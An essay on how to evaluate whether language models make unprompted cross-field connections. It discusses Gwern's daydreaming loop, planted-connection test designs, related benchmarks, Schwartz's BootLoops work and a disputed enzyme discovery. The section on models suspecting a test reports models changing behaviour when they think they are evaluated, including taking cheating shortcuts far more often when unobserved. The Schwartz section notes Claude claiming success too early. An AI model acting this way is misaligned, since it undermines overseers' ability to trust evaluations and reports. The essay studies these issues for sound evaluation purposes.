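A judge can assess only the connections a model proposes, and most tests elicit these by setting a problem, which helps the model considerably. Someone who asks what might help Raynaud's patients has told the model which disease to consider and what kind of answer to give, and the model can stop once it has one. Without a set problem, the model has to choose what to look at and decide whether a link is worth reporting and when to stop.

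This also makes the results harder to interpret. If a model reports nothing, it may have looked in the wrong place, missed the link, or noticed it and considered it irrelevant. If it reports fifty links, one may well be the link the evaluator had in mind, but that would be weak evidence of good judgement.

### Gwern's daydreaming loop

In 2025, the essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, took up Patel's question about why models with so much knowledge had made no discoveries. Gwern suggested that one reason might be that people's minds wander over old memories when they are not busy, whereas a model runs only when somebody gives it a task. A fairly simple scaffold could do the wandering:

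1. Draw two stored facts at random.
2. Show both to a model and tell it to find a non-obvious link, for example by considering whether they describe a similar problem in different fields.
3. Have a critic, which is another call to a model, score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Store the results that score well, so that later draws can combine them with other facts.

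The fourth step lets the loop link three or more facts even though it compares only two items at a time. If one pair is interesting enough to store, a later draw can add a third fact. The loop would miss a link whose facts are interesting only when all three are together, but Gwern suspects such links are too rare to matter.

The main obstacle is the number of pairs. For n facts:

Pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

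A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. If a model used 1,000 tokens on each pair, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, checking every pair once would cost $500 million. A million random draws would cover only about one pair in 500,000. Each result the loop stores adds about a million new pairs.

Gwern guesses, based loosely on people and without any measurements, that daydreaming would take at most about 20 times as much computation as the model's ordinary work. Gwern also suggests in the same passage that a good solution might take a hundred times as much as usual, which is hard to reconcile with that limit. Even at 20 to 1, if checking a pair takes about as much computation as an ordinary request, the model would have to answer 25 billion requests for every full pass through the pairs. Scott Alexander expected that models could learn which pairs to try. Gwern is less hopeful,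 because the most distant pairs may be the valuable ones.

With so many pairs, even a critic that wrongly accepted only one in 1,000 would store about 500 million bad links in a single pass, and the loop would then combine those with everything else. Current models may not be strict enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after trials with expert teams. The model tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

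*AutoDiscovery* (2025) uses surprise instead of a critic's opinion to choose hypotheses. Its agent explores a dataset without a set question and favours hypotheses for which the evidence most changes the model's beliefs. This measure agreed with human evaluations 67% of the time, so a model's surprise is only a rough guide to what people would find new. The model sometimes introduced variables that were not in the dataset, and prompt instructions did not fully prevent this.

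### Goedecke's prototype

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the programmer Sean Goedecke describes trying to build something like Gwern's loop with 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Even the first step was difficult, because when he repeatedly asked a model for a concrete fact, it kept giving the same few. He ended up asking Claude for twenty facts about one discipline after another and pasting the answers into a file. A loop that draws on the model's own memory may therefore cover far fewer pairs than expected from the arithmetic, and an evaluator would do better to draw facts from a collection of papers.

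The links were also vague. Given fungal networks and touch screens, a model might propose touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", without a workable explanation of how. Filling the context with poetry and miscellaneous facts to encourage more creative answers made no visible difference. Goedecke also struggled to judge ideas in subjects he did not know.

The results improved when he restricted the stored ideas to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem that he knew a lot about. The prototype then produced a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising. His report is informal and doesn't give the number of ideas he rejected, but the improvement makes sense because a problem gives both the model and the judge something to check a link against. However, the system was then answering a question under an instruction to combine ideas, and was no longer seeking.

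### Does a search on instruction count as unprompted?

Gwern's sample prompt arguably does not test whether a model combines knowledge unprompted, because it supplies both facts with an instruction to find a deep connection between them. The pair is drawn at random, so the model does none of the searching and only has to recognize a connection. The instruction also implies that a connection exists, which probably encourages vague links like the one Goedecke got. A more neutral prompt would state that most pairs are unrelated and allow "no connection" as an answer.

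The opposing argument treats the model and scaffold as one system. Nobody told that system which of 500 billion pairs to examine, and its operator may know nothing about either field. Research institutes also tell their scientists to look for discoveries, but we would not say the institute prompted a particular idea. If the loop had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's before 1986, it would be odd to deny it credit because its prompt asked for connections.

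I would not choose one of these for every purpose, because the same result can be both an unprompted connection by the system and recognition by the model.

 To learn what a model does by default, an evaluator needs a task that never mentions looking for connections.

### Planting a connection in an ordinary task

One way to test this is to hide two related facts in separate documents and ask the model only for routine work on the documents. Suppose a university gives a model 40 laboratory memos and asks for a table of their dates, departments and subjects. In one memo, biologists report that a trace of an invented chemical, DV-3, stops fish embryos from developing. In another, engineers report that a common type of aquarium tubing releases DV-3 in warm water. An attentive assistant would fill in the table and add that the biologists may want to check their tubing.

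The request to summarise the maintenance log in the turbine example was a simple version of this test. A fuller version compares several conditions:

| Condition | What the model gets | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pair | All 40 memos and the request for a table | Links the model volunteers |
| Matched control | The same, but the tubing releases a harmless chemical | False alarms |
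| Comments invited | The planted pair, with "Add any comments you have" | Links the model left out because nobody wanted comments |
| Told to look | The planted pair, and a request for links between departments | Links it finds when seeking on instruction |
| Both facts shown | The two memos alone, and the question whether they are related | Recognition |

The main result is the rate of volunteered links in the first condition minus the rate of false alarms in the second. The evaluator should also read the model's other remarks, because forty memos make 780 pairs and the evaluator planted a link in only one, so an unexpected link may be real. The request must also leave room for a remark. If another program will read the table, an added comment could cause an error, and the model should stay silent.

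The number of documents probably matters too. *InquiTree* occasionally gave research agents plausible but false results, and the agents tended to trust them. A longer context did not reliably help and may have strengthened their tendency to keep their account coherent. An evaluator could therefore repeat the test with 5, 40 and 200 memos.

### The closest existing tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine technical facts from different fields, an ordinary task and matched controls, but several cover parts of this test.

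The closest existing test is for personal assistants. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 tasks in which a fact about the user should change the answer to a request that looks unrelated. For example, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. When the fact was in its context, GPT-5-mini took it into account in 84% of tasks. When a memory system had to retrieve the fact from earlier conversations, the best result was 16%, even though most of these systems could usually produce the fact when asked for it directly.

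The systems failed because they searched for memories that resembled the request. If a user who owns a cat asks about lilies, the system has to identify lilies as a possible danger to cats and then search the memories for a cat. One agent could search up to fifteen times and still succeeded in at most 7.2% of tasks. Some of this difficulty is deliberate, because Li and colleagues discarded candidate tasks in which a standard search could match the fact to the request. But when they replaced retrieval with a profile of up to 200 lines that was always in the model's context, the model succeeded in 68.8% of tasks. This suggests that, for planted connections, a model may point out many links between pieces of information already in its context but very few that require it to retrieve the right document first.

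Li and colleagues point out that their test does not penalise a model that warns about everything. In one condition, the relevant fact reached the model's context in only 1 of the 125 tasks, but the judge credited the model with applying it in 12. At least 11 of those successes therefore came without the fact, perhaps because the model gave a standard warning. The 84% is far above that level, but many of the tasks concern health and safety, where developers probably train models to give warnings. That training may not lead a model to point out a link between two laboratory memos.

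Other tests plant something to find but tell the model to look for it. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) hid evidence of a workplace problem among about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents. The model had to find the evidence, name the problem and choose one of about 25 actions. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 40% on the final step. Every set of documents contained exactly one problem, so a model never had to conclude that nothing was wrong or decide whether to keep searching. *TIDE* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can decide when to stop, because its workspaces and code repositories contain several hidden problems. Searching in repeated rounds, guided by templates, found more of these problems than a single pass or several agents in parallel.

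A model may find useful information and still not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. On a set of command-line tasks, the agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in 37–50%. On a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, in over 90% of runs they saw a description of a command that returns the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

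The settings made a large difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed up 18% of the command-line solutions it saw with little reasoning and 46% with a lot. On software tasks, agents were less likely to follow up when they had a dedicated editing tool. The agents may have ignored the solutions because they were following a routine, or because using them looked like cheating. Connecting two memos wouldn't look like cheating, so the low rates may not apply to that kind of task.

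People also overlook things when they are focused on a task. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (chi-raag, 2025) describes a study in which students analysed data that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Students who had specific hypotheses to test were much less likely to notice the gorilla than those told simply to examine the data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it even with the open instruction, though these were single conversations with models that are now old. A human comparison for a planted-connection test should therefore give people the same routine task as the model.

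### Serendipity in a drug database

*Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to Swanson's kind of discovery. A *knowledge graph* is a database of items, here mostly drugs, genes and diseases, and the relations between them. For each of 1,529 questions, the researchers split the known answers into expected and surprising ones, then removed relations from the graph so that the surprising answers were no longer directly available. A model started from the expected answers and chose which neighbouring items to explore, up to three steps away.

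One of their ways to choose the surprising answers used a score:

Serendipity = α × relevance + β × novelty + γ × surprise

Relevance measures how close the surprising answers are to the expected ones in the graph. Novelty measures how little information the two groups share, and surprise measures how hard it is to predict one group from the other. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts, and the researchers adjusted them to fit experts' choices.

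The best model, DeepSeek-V3, found 13.4% of the surprising answers chosen by this score, 9.5% of those chosen with experts' help and 5% of those chosen by language models alone. The result therefore depends heavily on how the surprising answers are chosen, and even the experts started from rankings that language models had produced. The surprising answers were also known drugs for the condition, which the models may have read about in training. The instructions told the model to explore and gave it a starting point, so this tests whether a model can find connections when told to look for them.

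*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gave agents no task. Their behaviour fell into three patterns that recurred across runs, and it differed measurably between model families. Default behaviour is therefore regular enough to study. However, the experiment only classified what the agents did and did not measure whether they connected technical facts.

### Choosing the form of an explanation

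A test that hides two facts and a bridge between them fixes the form of the answer in advance. In real research, people must also decide what kind of explanation to look for. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests this using simulated systems called worlds. The title refers to *ansatz*, the physicists' term for a trial form of a model that specifies which quantities exist and how they interact before anyone estimates the numbers.

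In one world, an agent can measure two populations and control the supply of a nutrient. The populations compete only through two hidden resources, which the prompt does not mention. The agent runs experiments within a limited budget and writes its hypothesis as a short program. A separate tool finds the parameter values that best fit the data. Ji and colleagues test the final program on experiments the agent never saw, including new interventions and much longer runs.

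Nine AI models solved between 21% and 60% of 80 worlds, with GPT-6 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.1 second at 48%. In 268 of 490 failures, the agent had enough data to succeed, since a model of the world with the correct form would have passed if fitted to the agent's experiments.

The agents also had trouble deciding what to explain and when to stop, two of the choices that make seeking hard. They were told that some measurements might be uninformative, but in worlds with such measurements, they tried to explain at least one of them in 115 of 127 final programs. In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the final program predicted worse than an earlier one, so the agent would have done better to stop sooner.

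A smaller experiment tested whether agents could carry a mechanism from one world to another. Each related world shared a mechanism with a first world but applied it to different quantities. A control world matched the related one except that it lacked the mechanism.

| What the agent started with | Related world solved | Control world solved |
|---|---|---|
| A correct program for the first world | 15 of 42 (36%) | 2 of 42 (5%) |
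| No correct program | 5 of 64 (8%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

A correct program helped only where the mechanism applied, as an evaluator would hope. But these groups differ in more than the program, because the second includes 29 runs that started from the agent's own incorrect program, which may have misled it. A cleaner comparison is between agents that received the true program, which solved 10 of 36, and agents that started fresh, which solved 4 of 35. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9 if the runs are independent, but they all come from four sets of worlds.

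The agents also received the program as a starting hypothesis and did not have to think of it themselves, so the experiment tests connection with help. To test for unprompted connections, an evaluator could place the program in a library with fifty unrelated ones and let the agent decide whether to look there.

### When the model suspects a test

A planted connection tests unprompted behaviour only if the model treats the task as genuine. If it treats the task as a possible test, it may search the memos for something planted there, as it might after a bare hint, even though the prompt contains no hint.

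Such suspicions are common in current models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated was "significant, and not always verbalized". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's November report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The report gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed or by how much, as cheema points out. The rate could also be quite different for a routine table of memos.

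*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that measured such a change for cheating. peralice added a line to a task identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 7% of runs with the line, compared with 34% without it. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment.

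A model that suspects a test might report more planted connections because it reads the memos more closely, or fewer because it follows the instructions exactly and adds no comments. An evaluator can add the same line to half of the runs, in both the planted and control conditions, and compare the rates. If the line makes no difference, suspicion may not matter, or the model may already have been suspicious. Using real documents with only a sentence or two changed should make prior suspicion less likely.

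Discarding every run in which the chain of thought mentions a test is a poor solution. It misses suspicions that the model does not write down. It may also remove the runs in which the model read most carefully, since a careful reader would find the planted sentences odd. The model would then appear less likely to notice connections than it is.

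## Tracing who made the connection in real research

A model working on a real research project has less reason to suspect a test, and the evaluator doesn't have to plant anything. However, the evaluator no longer controls what the model reads. The published paper rarely helps, because authors usually write that "we" applied a method, whoever thought of it. The best evidence is in the transcripts, the full record of what people and programs gave the model and what it wrote. To trace a connection through them, an evaluator can:

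1. State the connection in one sentence that names both fields.
2. Find the first place where the second field, or a term that belongs to it, appears.
3. Identify who wrote that passage, which could be the model, a user, another agent or the author of an attached document.
4. Read everything the model had received before that point, including standing instructions, guides to its tools and notes from earlier sessions.
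5. Count the other connections the model proposed, and note who rejected them.

A model's connection between fields can look unprompted even when a person has unintentionally given it a hint. Suppose an engineer asks why the turbine seals keep failing and, during the conversation, pastes in an email in which a colleague complains about noise from the bat deterrents. If the model then suggests ultrasound in its fourteenth message, a person had already brought up acoustics.

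People can also steer a model by rejecting its suggestions. If the model proposes ten causes and the engineer rejects nine, the model named the right one but the engineer picked it out. Someone who knew less about turbines might have pursued one of the others, so it makes sense to record separately who chose the problem, who named the second field, who worked out how the method applied, and who judged that the result mattered.

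Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) gives enough detail to trace most of the contributions to a result in particle physics. The physicist Andrew Strominger chose a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. He and his collaborators could state the problem clearly but had failed to solve it. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a stronger internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. The account is good evidence that models can solve research problems, but it provides little evidence about whether they connect fields, because nothing in it involves a second field.

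### BootLoops

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, has used Claude to carry methods from one field to another on a large scale. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a collection of scientific programs, mostly written by Claude, that a language model can run and extend. The collection began with Feynman integrals, which physicists use to calculate what happens when particles collide. It has produced explicit formulas for 30 of these integrals, and Schwartz found no earlier calculation of 15 of them.

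In *vibe physics*, Schwartz described supervising Claude through more than 110 drafts of a single physics paper. This took two weeks instead of the usual year, but Claude was sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to check its work. In a later guest post on Anthropic's site, which NDTV Profit summarises, he changes his approach and recommends looking for "Claude-shaped" problems, which make use of the model's broad knowledge, its coding and mathematics, and its speed at reading papers and data. He reports 36 manuscripts in 18 fields over three months, on subjects that include the life histories of forest trees, human mutations and word stress in 6,072 languages.

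Published accounts of who made the connections differ in emphasis. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?*, says Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields because similar calculations come up in all of them, while Schwartz and experts in those fields steered it towards interesting questions. UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints* describes the system as searching other disciplines for unsolved problems with a similar mathematical structure. Schwartz's paper says Claude ran the computations while a human set the targets and the standards.

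These accounts are compatible, since Schwartz may have told Claude to look for other uses of the tools and Claude may have answered with population genetics. In that case, Claude named the second field only after a person asked for one, so the result would count as seeking on instruction. If Schwartz or a colleague had mentioned population genetics first, the manuscript would be evidence only that Claude can recognise a link and work out the details.

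In either case, Claude started with a set of methods and looked for problems they could solve. Most research starts with the problem, as when someone studying Raynaud's needs a method. Starting from methods is probably easier, because the model can describe exactly what its tools compute and look for that calculation elsewhere.

The toolkit also contains cues. Its instruction files describe what each program does and when to use it, and they include an instruction to look for an existing tool that fits before writing a new one. A model that reads them has a list of candidate methods and a reason to expect that one will apply.

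### One integral in two fields

The link between particle physics and statistics is a structural analogy, and a coin toss is enough to show how it works. Statisticians compare hypotheses by their *evidence*, the probability of the data averaged over whatever the hypothesis leaves unknown. If a coin has an unknown probability x of landing heads, and every value of x is equally likely beforehand, the evidence from a particular sequence of n tosses with k heads is:

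Z = ∫₀¹ xᵏ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dx = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

For eight heads in ten tosses, Z is 1/495. A fair coin would produce the same sequence with probability 1/1,024, so the data favour an unknown bias by a factor of about 2.1.

The expression inside the integral is a product of simple polynomials, x and 1 − x, each raised to the number of times its outcome occurred. Physicists can write Feynman integrals in the same form, with exponents that come from the physics instead of from counts. They have developed identities linking integrals whose exponents differ by whole numbers, which let them reduce thousands of integrals to a few. The same kind of identity links the evidence from datasets with different counts. For the coin, one more head multiplies Z by (k + 1)/(n + 2), so going from eight heads in ten to nine in eleven changes Z from 1/495 to 1/660.

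Biologists who reconstruct family trees from DNA have a larger version of this problem. They line up the DNA of several species, count the patterns that appear, and usually estimate the evidence for each tree by random sampling. Schwartz reports that a program built for Feynman integrals worked on these counts unchanged. For trees of four or five species, under simple models of mutation, the evidence is an exact fraction. According to UA.News, two possible trees for humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans are exactly equally probable. Random sampling could only have shown that the two probabilities were close.

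People had already built part of this link. Schwartz says no single ingredient of the toolkit is new. He cites algebraic statisticians who wrote their models in this polynomial form and, in 2009, computed such integrals exactly for small cases. To learn whether Claude joined two separate literatures, an evaluator would have to check, as Swanson did with citations, whether any of that work already referred to Feynman integrals.

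### Medicare's cut points and a method from 1958

Another transfer involves Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, which rates private insurance plans from one to five stars. For many quality measures, four cut points divide the plans' scores into five groups. Schwartz describes the aim as making the scores within each group as similar as possible, by minimising the sum of their squared distances from the group's average.

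Medicare uses a clustering procedure that can miss the minimum. One common version starts with every score in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger increases the sum least. Suppose we want to divide four plans, scoring 70, 74, 77 and 82, into two groups. The procedure first merges 74 and 77, then adds 70, which leaves 82 by itself and gives a sum of 24.7. Grouping 70 with 74 and 77 with 82 gives only 20.5, but the procedure can't reach this division because it never undoes a merger. The plan with 77 ends up in the lower group instead of the higher one.

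The statistician Walter Fisher published an exact method in 1958. It relies on the fact that if a division of the scores is the best possible, then everything before its last group must also be divided in the best possible way. With the scores in ascending order, let C(i + 1, j) be the sum of squares when scores i + 1 to j form one group, and let D(j, m) be the lowest total for the first j scores in m groups. Then:

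D(j, m) = minimum over i of [ D(i, m − 1) + C(i + 1, j) ]

A program calculates the values for one group, uses them to calculate the values for two groups, and continues up to five. For 500 plans with different scores, there are about 2.6 billion ways to place the four cut points, but this method is guaranteed to find the best one with about 373,000 comparisons.

According to UA.News, the authors estimate that exact thresholds for five ratings could have saved taxpayers about $1 billion over 2025–2027. But the regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires the clustering procedure for new measures, along with *mean resampling*, which averages the cut points over different subsets of the plans. So a rating that follows the required procedure is not a mistake just because the exact minimum lies elsewhere, and Medicare would have to change the rule to use Fisher's method. Someone who knows health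 policy has to judge whether that change would be worthwhile.

This connection between fields is a fairly short step, since clustering is itself a statistical method. The new part is applying Fisher's method to Medicare. The transcript would show whether Claude raised Medicare, the 1958 method, both or neither. If Schwartz asked for the exact optimum of Medicare's criterion, Claude only had to find a standard algorithm.

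### Schwartz's cautions

Many of Schwartz's reservations concern what Claude does after it finds a connection. NDTV Profit lists several: Claude claims success too early, works through long calculations instead of writing faster tools, and can't be trusted to judge what is interesting. Its results were often correct but unremarkable. An ecologist told Schwartz that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model. An evaluator who saw only the final manuscript might credit Claude with the ecologist's idea.

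Schwartz also says he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to accept them in others. Experts in those other fields therefore reject many of the bad proposals.

He also told Science News, as UA.News reports, that a model can identify what it can calculate but not always which questions matter to a field. The tool tends to rely on older, frequently cited papers, which may narrow its search. That seems consistent with the Medicare case, where the useful method was nearly 70 years old, and suggests that Claude may be better at applying well-known methods in new places than at finding obscure ones.

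Anthropic funded BootLoops, and UA.News describes Schwartz as a visiting researcher at the company, although his paper states that Anthropic does not endorse its views. These ties make his cautions more convincing, but the claims about what Claude found by itself would benefit from an independent reading of the transcripts.

### The enzymes that another team had already found

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. A dispute followed over whether Claude had found it independently.

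According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists have adapted for editing genes, also has repeating DNA next to the genes for its enzymes.

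NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had already identified the enzyme and said Claude's contribution was to recognise the pattern beside it. Nobody has yet established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had studied these enzymes for four years. For three of those years, they had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it in the process. Mestre said they had identified the repeating array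 and an associated protein more than a year earlier. He worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on this material, and asked whether Claude had reasoned its way to the result or been guided to it.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. NDTV notes that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work.

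The match between the findings is weak evidence of a leak. The pattern is in the DNA, so two groups searching similar databases could both notice it. If Mestre's account is correct, his team found it first, but we still wouldn't know how Claude found it. The evidence would be much stronger if the findings shared a detail that neither group could have read from the DNA, such as an unpublished name or the same mistake about where the array begins.

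Several records would help settle the question:

- **The prompts and the agents' transcripts.** Anthropic said its scientists gave "only high-level direction", but The Irish Times notes that they did not describe their precise prompts. A request for interesting enzymes is very different from a request to look for repeating DNA beside them. The transcripts would also show who chose the final 20 and whether a person drew attention to the array.
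- **The training data.** An independent auditor could search it for the team's sequences and terms, including any talks or abstracts that had become public. The auditor would also need records of which sources Anthropic used, because a search for exact wording can miss a paraphrase.
- **The Copenhagen team's dated drafts and conversations with Claude.** These would show exactly what the team shared, when, and with which version of the model.
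- **Access logs.** These would show whether anyone directing the search could have read the team's conversations.

Anthropic could also repeat the search using a model whose training data ends before the team first shared the finding. If that model identified the array about as often, the result could be explained without a leak. If it did so less often, the cause could be a leak or the older model's weaker abilities.

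Even if no information leaked, this would be a limited example of connecting fields, because the enzyme, the repeating DNA and the comparison with CRISPR all belong to molecular biology. Depending on the prompts, the example could still show that an agent noticed something nobody had told it to look for.

### Choosing a tool in mathematics

Mathematicians can often say precisely which branch a tool comes from, so a borrowed idea should be easier to trace. One of the BootLoops projects applies a tool built for particle physics to an old question about random walks.

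The *Watson integral* concerns a particle that hops at random between the points of a cubic grid, at rates that can differ along the three axes. It encodes the probabilities that the particle returns to its starting point. In 1939, G. N. Watson found an exact formula for the case where all three rates are equal. Later results covered cases where two are equal, in which the integral is a product of two complete elliptic integrals, a well-studied type of function. Schwartz reports a proof that no formula of this kind exists for arbitrary rates.

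The argument compares differential equations by their *order*, the highest derivative they contain. A complete elliptic integral satisfies an equation of order 2, so a product of two satisfies one of order at most 2 × 2 = 4. The simplest equation for the general Watson integral has order 5, and for general rates it does not break down into simpler ones. The product therefore can't equal the integral. The project found this equation, and proved that no simpler one exists, with Annihilator, a program written for Feynman integrals that had also helped with the evolutionary trees.

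Schwartz writes that "we" used the program Annihilator, so his account does not establish who thought of using it. He says Claude generally plans a calculation once it has a target, so Claude plausibly suggested the program. But Claude already had the toolkit's instructions on what Annihilator does and when to use it, so if it picked the program from the toolkit's list, it made the connection with help. The mathematician Noam Elkies and the physicist Thomas Grimm, co-authors of the forthcoming paper on the integral, could also have suggested the approach.

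The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, raises the same question. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who worked on the proof with Claude and says that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". This is strong testimony about Claude's contribution, but we cannot tell from the passage which tools the proof borrowed from elsewhere or who introduced them.

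OpenAI's disproof of a geometry conjecture using algebraic number theory is a stronger candidate for an unprompted connection, provided the prompt did not recommend number theory.

### Successes without a denominator

Even a perfectly documented success shows only that a model can make such a connection. Suppose two laboratories each publish ten unprompted connections, one after running 50 projects and the other after running 5,000. Their success rates are 20% and 0.2%, but a reader who sees only the papers would think the models were equally good.

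The 36 BootLoops manuscripts have the same limitation. If they came from 400 candidate problems, Schwartz and the experts considered 9% of the candidates worth writing up, and they could have dropped a sound connection because it was dull or because nobody had time. The problems were also found while looking for uses of the tools, so the 9% would not measure how often Claude volunteers a connection during other work.

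The large numbers reported for the enzyme search are counts of enzymes, not proposed connections. To calculate a success rate, an evaluator would need to know how many times the 950 agents flagged a finding as remarkable and how many of those findings held up.

Companies can collect records on the necessary scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool while protecting users' privacy. It found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A similar analysis could identify who first mentioned a second field, as long as someone checked a sample by hand. A research laboratory would have to keep the following:

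| Record | Why the rate depends on it |
|---|---|
| Every project, entered when it starts | Abandoned projects remain in the count |
| Everything the model could read | Shows the cue level |
| The first mention of the second field, and who wrote it | Separates the model's connections from those people suggested |
| Every connection the model proposed, and who rejected it | Shows how much people had to filter |
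| The result of each test, or a note that nobody ran one | Separates false alarms from untested ideas |
| The model version and the number of attempts | Prevents one success in 500 attempts from looking like one in one |

These logs would still omit the connections that the model missed. The laboratory could estimate how many there were by giving a random sample of projects to a panel of experts who had not seen the model's proposals. Suppose that, in the sample, the model had volunteered 12 sound connections and the panel found 20, with 6 appearing on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way:

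Estimated total = 12 × 20 / 6 = 40

The model would then have found about 12 of 40, or 30%. This estimate is rough because there are so few connections, and its 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 54%. The estimate also assumes that the model and the experts find connections independently. In practice, both probably notice the obvious ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, so the model's true rate would be below 30%.
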